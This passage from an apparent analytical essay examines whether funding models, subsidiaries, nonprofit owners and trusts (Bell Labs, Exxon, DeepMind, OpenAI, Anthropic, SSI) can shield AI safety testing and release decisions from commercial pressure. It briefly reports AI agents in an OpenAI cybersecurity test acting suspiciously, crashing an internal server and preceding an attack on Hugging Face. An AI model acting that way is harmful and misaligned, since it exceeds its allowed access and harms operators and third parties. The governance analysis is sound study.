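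Clark also found the memoranda that explained the decision. AT&T's managers feared that people would use the telephone less if they knew somebody could record them. Businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract, and callers might avoid obscene or ethically doubtful subjects. The managers had a huge business to protect and no experience of how customers would react, although their fear looks silly now.

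Wu's version is probably a little too dramatic. In the passage he quotes, Clark makes the narrower accusation that AT&T refused "to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from doing so. AT&T suppressed a working machine and a good deal of engineering knowledge, but the principle was already public, since the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had demonstrated magnetic recording in the 1890s. Even so, Americans couldn't buy an answering machine that used it until 1953.

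Hickman had the money, time and equipment he needed. He also didn't have to beat a competitor to launch, because AT&T had no serious rival. His work ran into trouble only when managers thought the result threatened the company's main business. His case suggests that secure funding isn't enough to protect safety research. A monopoly removes much of the pressure to hurry, but it also gives the parent company more to lose from an unwelcome discovery.

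Noll describes a smaller case from the 1970s, when AT&T was fighting the antitrust suit. He made a rough calculation and concluded that household telephone service was subsidizing business service, an embarrassing finding for a regulated monopoly. He says Bell Labs told him to leave as punishment, and he moved to a job at AT&T. His word is the only evidence for this, but he otherwise greatly admires the Bell System, which he calls "a benevolent monopoly", so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

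Research managers could protect unusual work that did not threaten telephone revenue. When someone at AT&T objected to experiments in computer music and art, Pierce and his superior, William Baker, defended them and the work continued.

### The staff who could stop a shipment

One group at Bell Labs, the quality assurance staff, could stop Western Electric from shipping a substandard product to a local telephone company. The group set standards for telephone equipment, tested finished products and inspected installations.

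The license fee paid for this group, and the California Public Utilities Commission had to decide whether it should. The commission's accountants argued that Western Electric should pay, as other manufacturers pay for their own testing. The commission disagreed because the testers approved equipment on behalf of the buyers, and having the seller fund them would defeat their purpose. Western Electric had a separate quality control operation to protect its own interests.

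This is the closest thing in the Bell System to a safety team with power over release, and admirers of the Labs give it too little attention. The commission's decision records that the testers had this power, but not how often they used it or whether an executive ever overruled them. AT&T owned the testers' employer, the manufacturer and nearly all of the buyers, so it could presumably have settled any dispute as it liked. The testers also had an easier job than an AI evaluator because they could compare a switch with a written standard, while there is no agreed standard for how much deception is acceptable in a model.

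The same fee paid for Bell Labs' physicists and its testers, but the physicists couldn't stop anything. The testers' power to do so came from the job AT&T had given them, so a laboratory could have the same funding without that power.

### Exxon's climate research

Telephones are fairly harmless, so Bell Labs is a poor guide to what happens when a company's scientists find that its main product is dangerous. The oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since a 1999 merger) is a better guide.

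Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers that ExxonMobil's scientists had written or co-written. Twelve of these, dated between 1977 and 2003, together contained 16 projections of future global temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, mostly with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

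Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if it matched observed warming within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63 percent. Some graphs included extra projections for high or low emissions, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed, or 83 percent. Twelve of the 16 projections passed another test that allowed for wrong guesses about future greenhouse gas levels. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, which matches independent academic and government projections within the margin of error.

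They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. The company's models averaged 72 percent. The predictions NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

One of the projections appeared in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers. Yet in 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about its main causes. In a response to the study, quoted in the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, ExxonMobil said its understanding had developed along with that of the wider scientific community.

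That reply has some merit. The study measures accuracy in hindsight, and nobody in 1982 could have known which projections would prove right. Two of the study's three authors have also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But by 2000 the company's scientists had been publishing projections for 15 years, and their results agreed with everyone else's. Hindsight doesn't explain why the chief executive was telling the public that reasonable predictions were impossible.

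Exxon treated its scientists better than AT&T treated Hickman in one respect, because it let them study the hazard and publish much of what they found in journals. But they had no control over what executives told the public or how much oil the company sold. An AI developer could likewise publish good research on deceptive models while its executives assured customers that the problem was too uncertain to justify a delay.

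### Who would pay a license fee for AI safety?

An AI developer could easily afford a fee on the Bell System's scale. At Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the 0.3 percent that the Bell System spent on research would be about $200 million a year, and a 1 percent fee would be about $680 million. Few customers would leave over a 1 percent price increase.

Making the fee last would be much harder. Anthropic has cheaper rivals, and no regulator guarantees that it can pass its costs on to customers. If growth stalled, its directors could cancel a voluntary fee at their next meeting. Even if they kept it, the money would fall with revenue, as it did at Lucent.

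The fee would also have to cover computing power. Researchers who study the newest models need access to those models and a lot of computing capacity, and a fixed sum buys less capacity when it is scarce. Capacity is likely to be scarcest around a big launch, when testers need it most. OpenAI was sensible to promise its Superalignment team a share of computing power instead of a sum of money. A better pledge would reserve capacity for particular months and let someone outside the product side enforce the reservation.

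A company with another very profitable business could use those profits to fund frontier AI research, as Google has done for its AI laboratory DeepMind. This is the nearest modern equivalent to AT&T's arrangement, and it leaves the parent with much the same control that AT&T had. Alternatively, a government could fund the research through a levy on every developer's revenue or computing power. The levy wouldn't require a monopoly because competitors in the same country would all bear the cost, though developers elsewhere could avoid it unless their governments imposed it too.

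Large customers might also pay, as the local telephone companies did. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to fund independent testers who could delay a faulty model, but they would mostly want those testers to look for faults that hurt them. A model could work well for these customers and still help someone make a biological weapon.

The fee would directly settle only one of the five safety-relevant research decisions, which is what safety work to fund, no matter who paid it. It would help with how long to test, since more testers with more computing power can do more before a deadline, but the product side would still set the deadline. The owner could still block a paper, as AT&T suppressed Hickman's work, and could still continue a training run or use a model internally against the researchers' advice. The testers could affect release only if the developer gave them something like the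 Bell quality staff's right to stop a shipment and found a way to keep its own executives from overruling them.

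## Can a research subsidiary stay independent of the company that owns it?

AT&T controlled every share in Bell Labs, so it could overrule the laboratory whenever it wanted to. A research subsidiary at an AI developer would start in the same position, although its owner could agree to terms giving it more independence. The closest test in AI is DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its founders spent years asking for such terms and never got them, and Google has since merged the laboratory into its main AI business.

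### What a subsidiary has and what its owner keeps

A parent company controls a subsidiary, usually by owning most or all of its shares. The subsidiary is a separate legal person that can own patents, employ staff, sign contracts and sue. In the UK it normally has to file its own accounts, which is how outsiders know about DeepMind's finances. Its directors run it, and the parent's executives can't directly give orders to its staff. This offers some protection that a department lacks, because a product manager who wants the laboratory's computing budget may have to get a contract changed.

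A research subsidiary's independence is weakly protected because the parent chooses the directors. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, whatever the director's contract says. A parent that owns all the shares wins every such vote. It has to give 28 days' notice, and the director can make her case at the meeting, so removing her might take a month.

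Directors' legal duties also do little to keep a subsidiary independent. UK directors must use independent judgment, but they must use it to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and here the only shareholder is the parent. The rule is more explicit in Delaware, where many American companies are registered. In Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. A director who delayed a profitable model against the parent's wishes would have trouble justifying the delay under either rule.

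The parent can usually get what it wants without a vote. A laboratory with no outside customers depends on the parent's payments or loans. Research contracts within a corporate group often give the parent the rights to inventions, in which case it could keep using a model even if every researcher resigned. If the parent pays the researchers partly in its own shares, a successful launch makes them richer even if the subsidiary is their legal employer.

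### Terms that could bind an owner

A parent can sign away some of this power, but many arrangements that look binding aren't. Appointing independent directors, for example, achieves little if the parent can dismiss them. UK courts have accepted one solution since *Bushell v Faith*, a 1970 case about a family company that three siblings owned equally. The company's articles, its internal rulebook, tripled a director's votes on any motion to remove him, so two sisters with two-thirds of the shares couldn't dismiss their brother. A laboratory could give an outside trust a special share that worked the same way. It would also need a clause that stopped the parent from changing the articles without the trust's consent, because a shareholder with 75 percent of the votes can normally change them.

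The parent controls both sides of a multi-year funding contract, so if it stops paying, the subsidiary's directors have to sue the company that appointed them. The contract therefore needs an outsider with the right to enforce it, or the parent has to put the money in a trust in advance.

The most direct protection would be to give an outside body a veto over certain decisions by the parent. The articles or a contract could, for example, bar the parent from releasing a model, moving the safety staff or dissolving the laboratory without that body's consent. A veto over release would work only if the laboratory also controlled the rights to the model, since otherwise the parent could release its own copy.

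All of these terms ask the parent to pay for research while giving up control over the results. A founder has the best chance of getting them before the sale, when the buyer still wants something. (UK regulators can simply require a big bank to put independent directors on its retail subsidiary's board, but nobody has that power over an AI laboratory.)

### The sale and the safety board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. The company had no product and almost no income. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. The founders wanted Google's money so they could concentrate on science, and Hassabis later said the deal had let them "not deal with products, do pure research".

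Google also promised DeepMind's founders that it would not use their technology for weapons or surveillance, and that a board including outsiders would oversee the safety of the work. The board met only once, in August 2015, at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival, with money from Reid Hoffman, who had also attended the meeting.

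In his biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) treats the board's meeting as a failure, and that seems right. People about to finance a competitor were poor choices to oversee DeepMind's secrets. But Google could have found new members and held a second meeting. It lost nothing by letting the board lapse, because no outsider had a right to insist that it continue.

### Six years of negotiation

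In 2015, Google reorganized under a holding company, Alphabet, which could own other ventures alongside Google. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of them, as the self-driving car unit Waymo soon did. Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed the idea, according to people familiar with the talks. They considered AI too strategic to spin off, and DeepMind's only customer was Google, whereas Waymo could expect many kinds of customers.

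The founders' next idea was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats for DeepMind, three for Google and three for independent outsiders. Google would have needed at least two of the outsiders to outvote DeepMind. The two sides got as far as a term sheet in 2016, according to Mallaby. A term sheet lists the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contracts, and usually neither side can enforce it.

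Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. This was reasonable from Google's position. Google was paying for the research and needed it for search and other services, and a board on which it held a third of the votes might have refused to hand the research over. The founders wanted independence for much the same reason, since the research would have needed little protection from commercial pressure if AI had been a sideline for Google.

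Mallaby also describes a plan to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, with $5 billion in pledges from outside backers. Many British charities use this legal form. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can buy control of it, and its members promise to pay only a small sum if it fails. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said they planned to break away from Google.

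The pledged money wouldn't have lasted long. DeepMind's UK filings show that it used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses in the five years to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year. At that rate, $5 billion would have paid for about two years and seven months. DeepMind spent less in 2017, so the money would have gone further at first, but the founders would have had to look for more just as frontier models became very expensive. They also needed Google's consent to take the existing company with them, including its code and patents.

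Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind had told staff that its talks with Google about independence were over. The founders had argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Mallaby had exceptional access to Hassabis, so his book may well explain the founders' reasons more fully than Google's. Even so, nobody seems to dispute that DeepMind asked for binding independence in several forms and Google turned them all down.

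### One customer

The UK filings also show that DeepMind had more than $7.8 billion in revenue in the five years to 2024. All of it came from other parts of Alphabet, which paid to use DeepMind's technology.

DeepMind's revenue was money Alphabet paid to its own subsidiary, so it doesn't suggest, as revenue normally would, that the company could survive without its owner. Tax rules require companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would pay, but they don't require a parent to keep buying. If Google had stopped buying, DeepMind's revenue would have fallen to zero, and DeepMind had no sales staff, outside contracts or product line to replace it.

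Having one customer also affects which research a laboratory does. A laboratory that sells to hospitals, banks and governments can justify itself to its owner by its usefulness to any of them. DeepMind could cite only scientific prestige and savings or improvements at Google, such as data centers that used less energy. Google was always likely to ask for more of those savings and improvements when its own business was in danger.

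### What DeepMind's distance from Google protected

For about eight years, Google asked little of DeepMind. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind gave AlphaFold's results to scientists for free. Hassabis let a financial trading project with more than 20 researchers and engineers fade away. According to a person who knew the finances, he promised a $1 million prize for the Go match without asking Google first, and Google's accountants had to rush to send the money.

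DeepMind had a great deal of freedom to explore, but it is much less clear that it could say no to Google. No one has described a case in which DeepMind stopped Google from releasing a product on safety grounds. Its freedom depended on Hassabis's standing and Google's enormous profits from search advertising, neither of which gave it legal protection.

DeepMind's health division briefly had some outside oversight. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers for the division, which worked with British hospitals. The UK's data protection regulator showed why oversight was needed when it found in 2017 that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In June 2018 the reviewers asked how well the division could resist if Alphabet told it to break one of its promises. That November, DeepMind announced that the team behind the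 division's main app would join Google, and the panel ended.

### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other big AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Alphabet had already reclassified DeepMind's costs. From 2023 it counted them as corporate costs instead of listing them under "Other Bets", its category for ventures with less immediate impact, because other Alphabet businesses were using the technology, Fortune (2023) reported.

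The merger gave Hassabis more authority over Google's AI than ever and made him responsible for its launches. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen employees a little over a year later and found that the merged unit, which was responsible for both research and commercial products, was having early difficulties.

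DeepMind visibly changed how it makes one of the five safety-relevant decisions, what to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required more approvals. The researchers said the company was reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad next to rival models. DeepMind said its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

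Google had reason to be careful about what it published. Its researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. Keeping the next such invention secret is ordinary business, and it might even slow the race between developers. Holding back a comparison because Gemini looks less safe is harder to justify, because customers and outside testers need that information most when it is unflattering.

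### The leadership change of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. Its planned flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The engineers Nolan interviewed blamed the model's weak coding ability, so we can learn little about safety from the delay. But it does show that a company under heavy pressure will sometimes hold back a model that isn't good enough to sell.

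On August 5, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the messages he and Hassabis sent to staff, Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". He made Kavukcuoglu responsible for frontier research, for developing Gemini, and for the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users. Kavukcuoglu is therefore now responsible for both the research and the product if a research finding conflicts with a launch date.

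People at Google disagree about how much this matters. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that it was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" of lost independence, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that other staff saw it similarly. A Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and denied that power was moving from London to California. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) notes competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back.

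In *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, 赵 quotes a calmer view from Mallaby, who said that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind's research for quite some time and that the announcement only made this official. He is probably right, since one of Nolan's engineers also said that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. That isn't very reassuring for anyone who hopes to rely on a subsidiary's independence, because much of the change would have happened before there was an announcement to object to.

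Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left on the same day to start a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a public purpose. He told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing. Dean's company will have its own owners, but Google will still have some influence if the company comes to rely on Google's computers.

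### The promise about weapons

Google's promise not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance is a useful test because its wording was fairly clear. Google made a broader public pledge in 2018, after staff protested a military contract, and dropped it in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, Nolan reports. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after arguing against the deal internally for months. OpenAI, xAI and others had signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products. So Google was under real pressure, and some people think a democratic government should be able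 to use the best models its companies make. But anyone who relied on the 2014 promise had no practical way to enforce it when Google changed its position.

Some of DeepMind's London staff are now trying to unionize. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. Recognition would give staff legal rights that Google couldn't cancel by reorganizing the company, a protection DeepMind's founders never got. But UK law can force an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so compulsory bargaining wouldn't give researchers a say over a model's release.

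### Where to put the people who test for harm

Google has reorganized the teams that review its AI for harm several times since 2022, and not always in the same direction. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes an early case, in which Google moved a group called RESIN into the compliance unit of its global affairs division in 2022. RESIN had stopped the release of AI image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes, although most teams didn't have to consult it. Google said the move would centralize governance across its products, but some members of the group worried about how it would affect their work.

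In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.

In August 2026, Google announced that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people into global affairs, which also runs lobbying and public policy. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report on the move. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers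 refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

The objection about information is the stronger of the two. Testers need early versions of a model, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and they need its builders to tell them what has changed since the last version. A team in another division has to ask for all of this. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that employees also feared they would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Google accepted much the same reasoning in 2024.

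The staff may be only partly right about independence. Had they stayed, they would have worked in an organization run by the executive responsible for shipping Gemini, whereas their managers in global affairs have no model to launch. AT&T had a similar reason for keeping Bell Labs' quality testers apart from the factory whose equipment they approved. But the people in global affairs have to persuade lawmakers that Google can be trusted, and a report that Google's newest model helps with biological weapons would make that harder. The team will probably feel less pressure from launch dates and more from concern about Google's reputation.

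It is not unusual to combine policy and safety in this way. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, oversees its legal, public policy and frontier safety governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a short professional profile. The team's location would matter less if the team could block a release, but none of the accounts of the move mentions it having that power before or after.

### The case for integration

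Some people think Google was right to bring DeepMind closer, partly because Google's products improved. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI responded by declaring a code red of its own. Two separate laboratories, one of them uninterested in products, would be unlikely to have caught up that quickly. Integration probably helped Google compete, but it does not deserve all the credit, because Google fell behind again within a year under the same structure.

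The better argument is that separation blurs accountability. When a separate laboratory develops a model and its parent sells it, each can blame the other if something goes wrong. At Google today, Pichai is clearly responsible for both, and Google is a listed company that courts, regulators and shareholders can question. It is less clear whom a 3-3-3 board would have answered to, since three of its members would have come from DeepMind and no voter or regulator would have chosen the rest.

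DeepMind's founders weren't obviously better guardians than Google. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should collaborate, so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. Independence from Google might have reduced the pressure DeepMind felt from shareholders without reducing the pressure from its own wish to be first.

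Pichai may be responsible for every decision, but outsiders can hold him to account only if they can see what Google decided and what warnings it received. Google's integration came with tighter limits on publication, and the public learned of the responsibility team's objections only because the Wall Street Journal obtained an internal email and message board discussions, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* notes.

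### Legal form or the owner's override?

Being a separate legal entity did not keep DeepMind independent of Google. It was a UK company with directors and accounts in 2016, when it was ignoring Google's commercial interests, and it still was in 2023, when Google took closer control. Google had always been able to overrule DeepMind, but it rarely had a reason to until it needed the research more.

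A different legal form could have given DeepMind more protection. If an outside trust had held a special share, and the articles had fixed the 3-3-3 board in place, Google would have needed consent to merge DeepMind with Google Brain. But only Google could grant those terms, and by 2016 it already owned everything it wanted. The founders had much more leverage in 2013, when Facebook was also interested in buying DeepMind. They used it to get promises about safety and weapons, which were much easier to break than a clause in the articles would have been.

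Even good articles of association wouldn't have guaranteed the laboratory's funding. Suppose an independent board had refused to release a model in 2023, when ChatGPT was threatening Google's main business. Google might have respected the veto and then declined to renew the funding, leaving the board to find almost $2 billion a year elsewhere. The board would have stopped one release, which might have been worth a lot, but the laboratory might not have survived long enough for it to make many more such decisions.

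DeepMind's founders were trying to limit their existing owner's control. Several of their former employees thought it safer to start with a different kind of owner and joined OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

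## Can a nonprofit owner, or having no products, remove the pressure?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity with no products, and since 2019 it has been a business controlled by a charity. It faced revenue pressure under both arrangements, but the charity kept some real power over releases. The charity's safety committee has formally asked for a release to be delayed at least twice. No one has shown that DeepMind's founders, or the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board, have done as much.

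### How a charity came to own a business

OpenAI's founding backers pledged $1 billion, but the company says it received only about $130 million in donations. Elon Musk, the best-known donor, left the board in 2018 after a struggle over who would run the laboratory. His support ended just as large models were becoming expensive to train.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, so until the company was enormously successful, investors had the usual reasons to want growth.

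Altman testified in May 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He was defending OpenAI against a lawsuit by Musk, but backers had given only about an eighth of what they promised, which supports his claim. That shortfall shows only that donors wouldn't fund frontier models. Another witness, Campbell, agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reports. A smaller charity might have done useful safety research on donations, probably by studying other companies' models.

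### Five days in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to make money for investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

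The staff had several reasons to revolt. Many admired Altman, and the board explained itself badly. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The charity had full legal control, but it couldn't run the company without the staff or Microsoft, which supplied the computing power.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. Gioino mentions reports that safety was part of the reason for the dismissal, but a law firm OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the board hadn't acted over product safety or the pace of development. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever, one of the directors, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, so a particular launch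 probably didn't prompt the vote. Employees who would quit over losing their chief executive might well accept a month's delay to a model.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and dropped its profit cap. CalMatters (2025) reported that the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change, so OpenAI had to bargain with them. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions and would not oppose the plan in court.

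Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. A contract gives it the right to approve what the company does on safety and security, and it can halt a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can't sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings and see its papers. The committee was much weaker when OpenAI (2024) set it up. It could only make recommendations, and Altman was one of the four directors who led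 it.

OpenAI can't cancel the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Google's promises to DeepMind had no similar protections. The Foundation could still weaken its own committee. It must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority and give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the agreement doesn't require the attorney general's permission for either.

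Most of the people who would make such a change also oversee the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition critical of the restructuring, reported that nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026, and that six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors, including Kolter, had to be serving only the Foundation within a year.

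Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, may be the second. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Given these views, OpenAI is very unlikely to have expected him to approve everything.

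The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict. Its stake is now worth close to $200 billion, so a 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value costs it about $2 billion. That is twice the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. If the committee holds back an important model, the Foundation may have less money for medical research. Under the rules, safety decisions can't take shareholders' gains into account, but a director could easily persuade herself that a charity's gains are part of the mission.

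### Two delays and an accident

When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

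This is the clearest known case of a nonprofit owner affecting release dates at a frontier AI developer. The evidence is weaker because Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or because of what danger. If a company never resists its committee, the committee may be strong, or it may ask only for delays the company can easily accept.

The committee may also deserve credit for the Astra delay, but the public accounts don't establish that. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) traces the decision to OpenAI's own researchers and doesn't mention the committee.

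OpenAI's worst accident happened before any release. On June 27, 2026, its staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain, which sets out this sequence, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it had known.

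The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. But the California agreement requires the company to provide whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and gives the Foundation's board the final say in a dispute. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation can require the company to provide them.

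### Anthropic's trust and its share listing

Anthropic gave a similar task to a trust that owns almost nothing. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members with no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust's power to choose directors would grow until it could elect a majority of the board.

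Anthropic's trust can do little besides choose directors. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release, it would have to persuade the directors it had chosen, or replace them and hope that their successors acted in time. The directors it has chosen include Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, which seems fair.

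Anthropic's directors also have looser duties than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. They therefore have to weigh the cost to shareholders of delaying a model for safety reasons, which OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore.

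The planned share listing would change who can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently override or abolish it, and a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, which Gioino describes, found that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Under the filing that Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26, the seven founders would jointly receive a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Selling more stock to the public wouldn't reduce that percentage. Employees would receive another special class of shares with votes on a few matters, and by Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

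The listing would therefore make it very hard for public investors to remove the founders for slowing down. But it would leave the override with people who run or work for the business, many of whom own stock. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, when their own shares were at stake, and Anthropic's staff might do the same.

Fried thinks trustees should be removable, because those who can't be removed may wreck the mission they are protecting. His example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the brand's Israeli license. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, the opposite of what the directors wanted, and later spun off its ice cream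 business.

Ben & Jerry's is a good warning that an owner who loses an argument may restructure the company. I'm less convinced by Fried's solution, because he expects trustees who can be removed to back off when investors strongly dislike a plan, and investors would strongly dislike a costly delay to a dangerous model.

Anthropic's trust is not known to have delayed a release. Anthropic did hold back an early version of Claude in 2022, partly because it feared starting a race, but the founders made that decision a year before the trust existed.

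### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe AI far more capable than people and to sell nothing before it was ready. They said this business model would leave their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Investors gave SSI $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion more in the spring of 2025, when they reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the backers, and SSI partnered with Nvidia in July 2026. SSI doesn't appear to have released or announced a model since.

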